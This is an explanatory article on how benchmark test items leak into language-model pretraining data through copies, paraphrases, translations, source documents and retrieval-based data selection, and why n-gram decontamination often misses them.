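# How test material reaches pretraining data beyond verbatim copies, and whether simulated contamination captures it

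## What benchmark contamination is and how a training corpus is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers, called items, that researchers use to compare language models. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, and it is of interest only as an estimate of how well the model handles that kind of problem in general. A model that solves 80% of 1,000 school maths problems ought to solve about 80% of other problems of the same kind, including those that no test contains. This inference is valid only if the 1,000 problems are new to the model, but language models learn from enormous collections of web text that also include published benchmarks.

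Benchmark contamination occurs when training data contains information about a benchmark item that can raise a model's score even if the model lacks the ability being tested. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, illustrate this with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Only someone who knows what each student had seen beforehand can interpret their scores.

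Suppose a model answers a share p of unfamiliar items correctly and a share q of leaked ones, and a fraction c of the benchmark has leaked. Its score is then (1 − c)p + cq, which is c(q − p) higher than the p it would score without leakage. With p = 60%, q = 100% and c = 20%, the model scores 68%. This formula leaves out any effect of leaked items on the rest of the benchmark, so it may understate the inflation. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded versions of some items and saw scores rise on other items of the same benchmark.

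### From a test file to a training corpus

An invented question makes the routes easier to follow:

> A baker packs 12 rolls in each box. She fills 7 boxes and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?

Suppose the answer to a test question is 89. The question's author adapted it from a newspaper profile of a bakery and published it, with the answer, in a benchmark file on a public website. Teachers then paste the question into worksheets, a pupil posts it on a forum, and someone replies with a worked solution.

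A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which a model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a good example of how one is built, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented each stage in *Olmo 3* and released the data. Their corpus began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 2013 to 2024. The baker question enters here once for every page that contains it. It can enter again through collections the team gathered separately, such as code repositories and academic PDFs.

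Software then extracts the main text and discards menus and layout. Extraction may drop an answer that sat in a separate box or place it far from its question, and formulas may lose their notation. Rule-based filters remove spam, pages in other languages, and documents that are very short, very long or repetitive. These filters cut the Olmo pool to 38.7 billion documents. They might remove a worksheet with three lines of text but would probably keep a long forum thread.

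Deduplication comes next. The Olmo team deleted documents with identical text, which left 12.8 billion, then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion, and then long repeated passages. *CuraWeb* (2026), a more recent English web corpus, went from 184.9 to 41.4 billion documents by removing exact copies alone. But these steps compare whole documents or long passages, and a test question is much shorter. Olmo's passage rule applies to repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, and the baker question has 109 characters. If forty otherwise different pages quote it, all forty can survive.

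A quality classifier scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text. For Olmo 3, the examples included chat transcripts and questions with explanatory answers, so a page that poses the baker question and explains the solution has a fair chance of a high score. The score matters in mixing, when developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team drew a training set of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion, repeating the best web pages up to seven times and raising the share of science, maths and software.

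Synthetic text, which a language model writes, can add new versions of the question to the corpus. The Olmo team reserved synthetic question-and-answer data for midtraining, a 100-billion-token phase after the main run. For one dataset, they had a model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. This process could turn a thread about the baker back into a test question, with new wording and added wrong answers. Other developers use synthetic text earlier. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists it as part of the main pretraining mix of about 8.2 trillion tokens.

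Developers also search the data for benchmark items and remove the matches, a step they call decontamination. They do this at different stages. *FLUX* (2026), a pretraining dataset, applied decontamination to the raw pool before any other processing. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on midtraining and the long-document phase that followed, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, screened the data for continued pretraining (further training of an existing model on general text), the closing phase and fine-tuning. If the search runs before a model rewrites documents into synthetic text, it does not cover the rewrites.

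The last stage, post-training, prepares the pretrained model for use. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it is rewarded for good answers. Developers collect new prompts for both. The baker question can enter here too, this time with a worked solution and in much the same format as the test.

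### Copies, paraphrases and sources

A worksheet that reproduces the question word for word is an exact duplicate, and differences in formatting do not change that. A semantic duplicate poses or solves the same task in different words:

> Seven crates hold a dozen buns apiece, and five buns remain on the tray. What was the size of the whole batch?

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark item. This definition includes more general problems, such as a lesson on multiplying the number of boxes by the number of items in each and adding the remainder. One of their real examples comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the reference solution uses a stack. The matching text in Olmo's midtraining data uses recursion instead and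 shares almost no lines with the reference solution.

Training on the newspaper profile of the bakery is source-document exposure, meaning the model has read the text the item came from but not the item itself. The effect on the score depends on whether the test supplies that text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, that 94% of the examples in DROP, a reading-comprehension test, overlapped with their training data. Every matching document contained only the passage, without the questions or answers. Since the test supplies the passage, they did not consider the overlap meaningful cheating. Angulo and colleagues describe the opposite case, a private genomics benchmark built on published case reports that are not included in the test. A model that has read a report can recall the association it is supposed to work out. The same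 concern applies if the bakery profile mentions 89 rolls and the test does not include the profile.

Dose is how often an item occurs in training, in any form, either as a count or relative to the other data. Suppose forty pages with the baker question survive and ten of them score well enough to be included seven times each. The question then occurs 100 times. At roughly 30 tokens each, that is 3,000 tokens in 5.9 trillion, or one in two billion. The same 100 occurrences would be about sixty times as dense in a midtraining set of 100 billion tokens.

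### A 13-gram filter by hand

Most decontamination tools look for n-gram overlap, a run of n consecutive words or tokens that a benchmark item and a training document share. Brown and colleagues used runs of 13 words, after converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation. *Tmax* (2026), a training recipe for AI agents that work in a computer terminal, still checks its data with a sliding window of 13 tokens and flags a task after a single match.

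The baker question has 24 words, so it contains 24 − 13 + 1 = 12 13-word runs. The first is "a baker packs 12 rolls in each box she fills 7 boxes and", and the last starts at "boxes" and ends at "bake". A worksheet with the verbatim question matches all twelve. The version with crates and buns shares only the words "a" and "and" with the original, so their longest common run is one word and the filter lets it through.

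A filter that checks for 13-word matches can miss a question after a single word is changed. Replacing "boxes" with "cartons" changes the twelfth of the question's 24 words, which leaves unchanged runs of only 11 and 12 words. One well-placed substitution is enough for any question of up to 25 words.

Shorter windows catch such small edits. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Qwen2.5-Coder removed training text that shared any 10-word run with a test set. That rule would catch the "cartons" version. Shorter windows also produce more false alarms, and Brown and colleagues set a floor of eight words in their overlap analysis because shorter runs matched by chance. Any window long enough to be useful would still miss the crates version.

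Exceptions in the filtering rules can also let test material through. Brown and colleagues ignored any 13-gram that appeared in more than ten training documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate, so a test question copied on forty pages would stay in the training data. A bug also made their filter fail on long documents such as books. *MixtureVitae* (2025) drops common words before forming 13-grams, which focuses the match on content but shortens the test item. With an ordinary list of common words, the baker question keeps about 14 words, enough for only two 13-grams.

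Newer tools score a partial match. The open-source program decon, which the Olmo team wrote and the FLUX and Jais developers also used, samples n-grams from a training document at regular intervals. After a hit it expands in both directions, tolerating some mismatches, and computes

O = (summed weight of the item's n-grams found in the passage) / (summed weight of all the item's n-grams),

where rarer n-grams weigh more. The question counts for most of the final score, with the answer and any accompanying passage as supporting evidence. The *Jais 3* developers used 8-token runs and a threshold of 0.8. Treat each word as one token and give every run equal weight, and the "cartons" version keeps 9 of its 17 runs, a score of 0.53. A perfect match on the answer, which carries a quarter of the basic weight, lifts this to about 0.65. The altered question still passes.

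Sampling can miss short items. A shared span of ℓ tokens contains ℓ − n + 1 runs of length n, so a tool that checks every m-th position is certain to hit one only if m is at most ℓ − n + 1. The Jais developers calculated that decon's default interval of 10 put 7.61% of their benchmark entries at risk of being missed; an interval of 3 reduced this to zero. A shorter interval helps with verbatim text, but no standard method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of semantic duplicates drawn from real training data.

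### Sorting by transformation and by remedy

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, sort contamination by what happened to the test set on its way into the corpus. They write the leaked data as f(D), where D is the test set and f is one transformation or several in succession. Two kinds act on the set as a whole. Selection leaks only some items, and distribution scatters them among unrelated text. Three more act on single items:

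- Masking removes part of the item, for example the baker question but not its solution.
- Noising changes the surface, as the crates version does, or substitutes another acceptable answer.
- Augmenting adds material, such as four answer options.

A multiple-choice paraphrase in the middle of a forum page combines noising, augmenting and distribution.

Their definition requires a signal about the correct answer, so a model that has seen the test questions without their answers, or has been trained on similar problems from elsewhere, does not count as contaminated. Ravaut and colleagues use a broader definition that includes questions without answers, which they call "input contamination".

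Angulo and colleagues start from the position of someone about to publish a score, who needs to know which threats remain after the precautions already taken. Their five types follow from the remedies that fail:

| Type | Example | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The baker question is in the corpus, in any wording | – | Keeping the test private; removing items from training data |
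| Derivative | The bakery profile is in the corpus | Keeping the test private | Control of sources; items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The item asks for next year's bakery sales, and the training data already report them | Control of sources | Items about events still unresolved when training data end |
| Distributional | A new question about a florist follows a pattern that training has drilled | Writing new items after the training cutoff | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
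| Acquired | The model finds the answer online during the test | Every remedy on the training side | Cutting network access; reviewing the logs |

Acquired contamination happens during the test and does not change the training corpus. Treating the distributional type as contamination conflicts with Palavalli and colleagues, who consider practice on related problems legitimate learning. Whether it is legitimate depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Drilling box-and-remainder problems is fair preparation for a test of skill at those problems, but a high score on a familiar template is little evidence of general reasoning. The scheme has had only a limited trial so far. Two outside coders used it to record what 29 documents disclosed about contamination. Few of the documents addressed derivative or distributional contamination, so the coders' agreement on those types was mostly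 agreement that a document disclosed nothing about them.

The two schemes also classify the crates version differently. Angulo and colleagues count it as direct contamination, like a verbatim copy, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented exposure to a rewording of the published question. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, instead treat "rephrased samples" as a separate problem because small changes defeat n-gram matching. Spiesberger and colleagues also use a separate category, "soft contamination", for training on semantic duplicates.

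Treating semantic duplicates as a separate class is more useful for studying what remains after filtering, but they do not fit neatly inside the direct type. A programmer can write a list-flattening function without having heard of MBPP, so keeping the benchmark secret would not have kept that function out of the corpus. Semantic duplicates therefore include both disguised copies of test items and independent solutions to common tasks. A corpus search finds both and often cannot distinguish them.

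### Planted items and real exposure

Most of what researchers know about how contamination affects scores comes from simulated contamination, in which they plant benchmark items in training data in a known form and number, then measure the change in score. They often hold back part of the benchmark to compare seen items with unseen ones. For instance, Palavalli and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on test sets they had transformed in each of the ways above.

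Natural contamination arises while developers build a real corpus, and no such record of it exists. The baker question might appear as three worksheets, a forum thread with a wrong answer, a flashcard and a newspaper profile, some of them repeated seven times and scattered through trillions of tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues put the natural rate of semantic duplicates at about 4 items in 10,000, but this average doesn't show which test items the duplicates match or when they appear in training. It is unclear whether an effect measured on planted copies, which are uniform in form and known in number, can predict how such a mixture affects a score.

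## Test items reused on other sites, in other datasets and in other languages

The simplest way for a test item to reach a corpus is on a web page that repeats it. How the item got onto the page affects whether the benchmark's creators could have prevented the leak and whether the answer appears with the question. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched several large corpora for items from 24 benchmarks and traced seven of the matches to the pages they came from.

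### Which way the text travelled

Many benchmarks take their items from the web. AIME-2024 consists of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Xu and colleagues found one of these problems, with its answer, on Art of Problem Solving, a website that publishes the competition papers. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in real software, draws on issue reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. One of its items appeared, without the fix, on a site that records proposed code changes. In both cases, keeping the benchmark secret would not have kept the text off the web, because it was public before the benchmark existed.

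Some new datasets also reuse benchmark questions. One dataset on Hugging Face takes questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and pairs each with a deliberately faulty solution to test whether models detect the error. Xu and colleagues identify this dataset as the main source of their GSM8K matches. Training on it exposes a model to the questions but not the right answers, which counts as contamination under the broad definition of Ravaut and colleagues but not under that of Palavalli and colleagues.

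*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a more damaging case in the training of Soofi S, a German and English model. Its developers had built a training dataset from paraphrased training splits of 25 benchmarks, in both languages. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training split, but its only file carries Hugging Face's default label, "train". The pipeline chose files by label, so it took in the whole test set. The same error let in three other benchmarks.

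Nothing in the training curves revealed the mistake. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the final phase, while the coding benchmark HumanEval gained 18.3 points. Outsiders found the leaked items by reading the published dataset. The developers report no matching run without those items, so it is unknown how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak. They now check every benchmark against a list of genuine training splits, which addresses the cause. They also added an n-gram screen, but it would have missed most paraphrases and German translations.

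Papers and blogs leak items by quoting them as examples. One GPQA question reached a crawl through a blog post that printed it, with permission, to show how hard the test is. An item from OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, leaked through a research paper that restated the correct option as a sentence about what a hawk hunts. Quotation affects few items, but if writers reuse the same example, it could appear many times in the pretraining data.

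A test item can match text on a website without either being copied from the other. Xu and colleagues matched a question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to a website of multiple-choice questions that listed the options in a different order, and they describe the two as coinciding. Both probably came from the same source, since Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, list student exams as the origin of MMLU. They also searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA online. TruthfulQA's creators wrote its questions themselves, so most of those pages probably took them from the benchmark. When people checked the search tool's results, 86% of the items it flagged were online, but it had missed many others, so the true share may well be higher than 47%.

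### Searching 46 terabytes

Xu and colleagues needed an index that could find any string in a corpus without taking up several times as much space as the text. They adapted the FM-index, a compressed structure that geneticists use to search DNA sequences, and reduced the index to 44% of the text's size. They used it to index about 46 terabytes: the Pile, a research corpus from 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus that extends to 2022; and three Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025.

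For each benchmark they tested up to 1,000 items. They cut an item into 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and computed

η = (number of the item's strings that occur in the corpus) / (number of strings in the item).

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. The baker question yields 14 such strings. If the corpus holds only the version with "cartons" instead of "boxes", only the last two strings match, so η is 14% and the item counts as clean. The method therefore finds little beyond near-verbatim copies. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that tolerates substituted words, found 36 benchmark items that exact search had not flagged as dirty. The formula can also overstate contamination, because the matching strings can come from different pages.

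The table shows the percentage of dirty items. The last two columns come from the project's online bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which extends the search to crawls up to June 2025.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Jan 2025 | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
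| ARC-Easy | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| OpenbookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME-2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Small differences in this table mean little. AIME-2024 has 30 problems, so 10% is three of them. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. For GSM8K in January 2025, the paper gives 5.5% in one place and 76 items in 1,000 in another, and the bulletin gives 5.0%.

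The origin of a benchmark explains part of the pattern. MMLU and the two ARC sets come from student exams, and around 30% of their items are dirty in DCLM-baseline. Paid crowdworkers wrote the questions in CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, where the rate is 1% or less. But crowdworkers also wrote OpenbookQA, and 15.6% of it is dirty, so questions newly written for a benchmark can spread widely after publication. DCLM-baseline tends to have higher rates than a single crawl, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because it collects high-quality pages from a decade of crawls.

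A question without its answer is less useful to a model, so Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching page contained (percentages of dirty items):

| Match | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Jan 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| Question with answer in prose | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question only | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
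| False match | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The model received a single excerpt of about 850 characters per item. It would have recorded "question only" if the answer was further down the page or on another page, so the true share of questions with answers may be higher. In the January crawl, some of the question-only matches must come from the GSM8K dataset with faulty solutions.

SQuAD's 40.1% is the highest rate in DCLM-baseline and the easiest to misread. Each SQuAD item gives the model a paragraph from Wikipedia and asks a question whose answer is a phrase in that paragraph. For such reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the paragraph and not the question, so the 40.1% largely measures how much of the source text the corpus contains, much like the overlap with DROP that the GPT-3 developers dismissed as harmless. SQuAD takes many paragraphs from each article it uses, so a few pages can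 change the rate a lot, which may be why it jumped from 2.7% to 33.0% in a month.

The reading tests also affect how the model sorts items by answer. SQuAD and a similar set, CoQA, supply 493 of the 1,737 dirty items in DCLM-baseline, and a paragraph that matches one of these items will usually contain the answer phrase. But even if the model put all 493 in the top category, questions with answers, about 76% of the remaining dirty items would still belong to that category.

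The bulletin's newer figures show that a single crawl can contain most of a maths benchmark. GSM8K was almost absent from the older corpora. The share of its sampled questions found in the crawls stayed below 8% from January to April 2025, then reached 74.2% in May and fell to 7.3% in June. For MGSM, a multilingual benchmark made from 250 GSM8K problems, the share reached 72.8% in the same May crawl. A plausible explanation is that the crawler picked up one or more copies of most of the test file that month. Developers usually combine many crawls, as the Olmo 3 team did with 104, and before filtering, any corpus that included the May crawl would contain at least 74% of the sampled GSM8K questions.

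Whole test files can also enter pretraining data by routes other than web crawls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep generating text past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other test items in their original order, including a typing error in HumanEval. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, with reference answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

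HumanEval's rate in the bulletin never exceeds 0.6%, so ordinary web pages are an unlikely source for a nearly complete copy. The copy could instead have come from a code repository or a ready-made dataset. The crawls may also hold more of HumanEval than the search found, since text extraction can alter the spacing of code and break an exact match. The gap between the two models suggests that contamination depends heavily on how each developer collects and screens data.

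### Reading the source without the question

The SQuAD matches are mostly source-document exposure, and researchers disagree about whether that is contamination. Angulo and colleagues class it as derivative contamination and argue that it is endemic in fields such as medicine, law and cybersecurity, because someone has to document the facts publicly before an expert can write a question with a defensible answer.

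*Measuring what Matters* (2025) supports this view. Its checklist for benchmark designers recommends investigating whether common training corpora contain a benchmark's source materials, because a memorised partial answer can undermine a test of how a model reaches its conclusion. There is also some evidence that related text leaves a detectable trace in a model. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), a detector called CoDeC gave scores near 100% for datasets that a model had trained on and up to 60% for some that it had not trained on but that resembled its training data. However, these detector scores don't show that related text raises test scores, and a dataset that only resembles the training data is less closely related to it than a test item is to its source.

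Other benchmark designers think the worry is overstated. *RPC-Bench* (2026) tests how well models understand research papers, some of which may have been in their training data. It argues that recalling parts of a paper is not enough, because the questions require combining evidence from several sections, and notes that newer models do not consistently score higher. The second argument is weak because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides the papers they were trained on, so an uneven trend reveals little about exposure.

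*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar case for FLAME, a system that generates new problems from existing material. To check for contamination, its developers hid one answer option and asked models to reproduce it. They concluded that new problems resist contamination better than older benchmarks, even if a model has read the source material. But their check detects memory of an item's wording, so a model that had learned the answer from the source without ever seeing the item would pass.

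As with drilled templates, whether prior access counts as contamination depends largely on what the score is supposed to show. Angulo and colleagues count it only when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability claimed for it. By that standard, a model that read a chemistry textbook and then answers factual questions about chemistry is not contaminated, because the questions are meant to test knowledge of those facts. If textbooks counted as contamination, no test of knowledge could be free of it. The bakery profile is different because the question is supposed to test arithmetic, and a model that remembered the 89 rolls would not need to do any.

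Exposure to source documents is therefore best treated as a separate mechanism that counts as contamination for some tests but not others. A corpus search cannot distinguish these cases because it finds the source text in both. A better method would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the source documents and one without, and compare their scores on items written from those documents.

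### The same item in another language

Translation changes nearly every word of an item but leaves the task intact. A German version of the baker question might begin "Eine Bäckerin packt 12 Brötchen in jede Schachtel", which shares only "12" and "in" with the English. Angulo and colleagues count both translated and paraphrased items as direct contamination.

Some translations are deliberate, such as MGSM or the German GPQA questions in the Soofi data. Others are a by-product of translating web text in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) machine-translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens for pretraining. Some languages have versions from two or three translation systems, so one English page containing the baker question could yield up to 57 translated copies.

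Idahl and colleagues did not decontaminate the released corpus, judging the risk low, but they trained models with and without n-gram decontamination of the English source. They concluded that contamination does not explain why their models outperformed ones trained on native text. The comparison is reassuring about verbatim English items and their translations, but an n-gram filter would have left paraphrased items in both training sets.

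The first detailed evidence that translated items can raise English scores came from Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They translated the test sets of three benchmarks into seven languages and continued pretraining two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, on one translated set at a time until the models had memorised it. Then they tested the models in English. These are LLaMA3-8B's scores, in per cent:

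| Language of the planted test set | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 |
| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 |

The gains were largest on MathQA, perhaps because numbers stay the same in translation. Training on the Chinese and Korean versions of ARC-Challenge lowered the score. Yao and colleagues attribute this to poor translations, which LLaMA3-8B had produced itself. The three text-based detectors they tried flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translated items.

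These results show what can happen in an extreme case, when a model is trained heavily on a whole test set in a single language. Yao and colleagues also put every test item in the training data, so they had no unseen items with which to measure how much of the gain came from practice with the format. A translated question that appears among trillions of other tokens could have a much smaller effect.

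Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English training data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items in Arabic. English MMLU scores rose with each step for all four models, by between 2.8 points (Qwen3-1.7B) and 11.3 points (Mistral-7B) at full exposure. Part of the rise may have another cause, because adding test items also enlarged the training set. Gemma-3-1B started at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its gain to 28.4% could come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure. Abbas and colleagues describe the set-up as a proxy, not a reconstruction of how leaks arise in pretraining.

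There is little evidence from contamination that was not planted for study. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) still describes leakage from English test data into translated versions as poorly characterised. The best-documented case comes from machine translation. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Bloomz, a multilingual model whose developers had included the translation benchmark FLORES in its fine-tuning data. FLORES-200 contains the same sentences in about 200 languages.

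Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference translation, when it translated FLORES into any of eight languages. It scored close to zero on two other test sets, which covered translation from English into three of those languages. On FLORES, it also scored above 10 for some translations from Ewe and Māori, which were not among its training languages, and beat a Llama model with no reported exposure to that test set. Tan and colleagues conclude that Bloomz had memorised the target sentences and could retrieve them from an input in another language. Paraphrasing the input often did not prevent this retrieval.

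Tan and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect by fine-tuning Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages. As with Bloomz, the contamination carried over to other languages, and BLEU rose by up to 16 points for most language pairs left out of training. But scores on COMET, which measures similarity of meaning, fell for nearly all pairs, whereas Bloomz had high COMET scores wherever its BLEU scores were high. They suspect that Llama memorised some sentences so heavily that it translated the rest worse.

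## Retrieval pipelines that select or generate training text

A leaked test item on a web page affects a model only if the page reaches the training data. Developers keep a small part of what they crawl, and they search for the text they expect to be useful. When they search for maths, science or clear explanations, much of what they find looks like exam material, so the search can unintentionally select leaked test items. Some pipelines only select pages, while others also turn them into new questions and answers.

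### Finding pages that resemble a seed set

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a maths corpus from a pool of 40 billion web pages. They took 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical web text, as a seed set, and 500,000 random pages from Common Crawl as counterexamples. They trained fastText, a small classifier that judges a text by its words and short phrases, on both sets. They then used it to score the whole pool and kept the top-scoring pages, about 40 billion tokens in the first round.

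This round missed many maths pages because the seed set was too uniform. The team therefore looked for websites where the classifier had selected more than 10% of the pages, marked their mathematical sections by hand, and added the missed pages from those sections to the seed set. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages with 120 billion tokens.

The website step can also bring in test items. A site that publishes competition papers, such as Art of Problem Solving, would probably pass the 10% threshold. Its problem pages could then become seeds even if the classifier had scored them too low to keep.

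To decontaminate their training data, Shao and colleagues removed any text segment that shared a 10-word run with a maths benchmark such as GSM8K. For benchmark texts of three to nine words, they looked for an exact match. Like other n-gram filters, this method misses reworded items.

Newer pipelines have automated the manual work. *MegaMath* (2025) used a language model to label pages for the second round and added worked solutions to the seeds, which probably makes the classifier favour pages that solve problems step by step. *OProver* (2026), a system that proves theorems in the formal language Lean, starts from verified proofs and adds high-scoring pages to its seeds after each round. It then compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and drops every page that is not close to any seed. This step can keep a reworded version of a seed even when the two share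 few words, so if a benchmark item is among the seeds, its semantic duplicates are likely to survive.

### Ranking pages by similarity to benchmark items

Benchmark items can also serve as the seeds. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. For each of more than 14,000 examples from ten benchmarks, answers included, BETR ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by embedding similarity. A document's score is its best rank across all the examples, so a page very close to one item scores higher than a page moderately close to many. The developers train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, apply it to the full pool, and keep the best-scoring 10% of tokens.

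A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks with BETR and 63.3% with unfiltered data. The choice of target also strongly affects scores. In smaller runs, the MMLU score was 53.0% when the target was MMLU alone and 28.7% when it was HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage.

The developers used only the training splits of benchmarks as targets, except for Lambada, a word-prediction test with no training split. For Lambada, they used a third of the test set as targets and scored the models on the rest. In one of their two data pools, they also removed passages that shared runs of 8 to 13 words with the test sets, along with up to 200 characters on each side. They did not filter the other pool, Nemotron-CC, this way. It contains 1.9 trillion tokens of text that a model had rephrased, which this kind of matching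 cannot check.

To test whether leaked items explained the gains, they varied both precautions. Targeting the test splits gave an average of 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the training splits, and skipping decontamination gave 62.5%, compared with 62.3% with it. They concluded that BETR does not depend on test-set leakage. This is convincing for verbatim copies, but the first comparison also suggests that restricting the targets to training splits is a weak safeguard, since both splits lead to equally useful pages. A reworded test item can easily lie close to a training example on the same topic.

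Most of the selected text is probably related material rather than disguised test items, because even the top-ranked pages had a similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest benchmark example. But for some benchmarks, related material can include the answer. HellaSwag takes many of its passages from the how-to site WikiHow, where the correct continuation is the next sentence on the page. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of French and English models, found that for 19% of HellaSwag's WikiHow items, Olmo 2's training data contained the end of the prompt followed by the correct continuation. Ranking pages by similarity to HellaSwag could bring in more of these source pages.

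Benchmark-like pages can also influence training indirectly. *OPUS* (2026) collects 30 million tokens of the web text closest to benchmark validation items. At each training step, it favours candidate text that would change the model in the same direction as training on that collection would. A leaked item in the collection could therefore affect which other documents the model learns from.

### How selection concentrates leaked pages

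Suppose a pool has N pages, of which L contain leaked items. A pipeline keeps a share a of all pages and a share b of the leaked ones. The density of leaked pages is L/N before selection and bL/(aN) afterwards, so it rises by the enrichment factor

E = (bL / aN) / (L / N) = b / a.

A hypothetical pipeline that keeps 1% of all pages but 90% of the leaked ones raises the density of leaked pages 90-fold. In general, the density rises by a factor E = b/a, where a is the fraction of all pages kept and b is the fraction of leaked pages kept. Since b cannot exceed 1, E cannot exceed 1/a. This limit is 5 for the experiments in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which keep 20% of a 150-billion-token pool, and 10 for BETR. It is about 1,100 for DeepSeekMath, which kept about 0.09% of its pages.

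A large increase in the density of leaked problems can be less alarming than it looks. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports that mathematical content makes up under 1% of Common Crawl. A perfect maths classifier would therefore make leaked maths problems over 100 times denser by dropping everything else, but their share among maths pages would stay the same.

Selection also never adds leaked pages. It increases the model's exposure to them only if developers train on the selected text for more passes than they would have in an unfiltered mix. Shao and colleagues drew 56% of a 500-billion-token training run from their 120-billion-token corpus, so the model trained on each page about 2.3 times on average. If 36 pages with reworded versions of the baker question remained after selection and filtering, the model would train on a version of the question about 84 times.

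Decontamination after selection multiplies the enrichment factor by the share of leaked pages that it misses. In the 90-fold example, a filter that removed 95% of verbatim copies would reduce their enrichment to 4.5-fold. For reworded items, the best removal rate Spiesberger and colleagues measured was 6.5%, which would leave an 84-fold enrichment.

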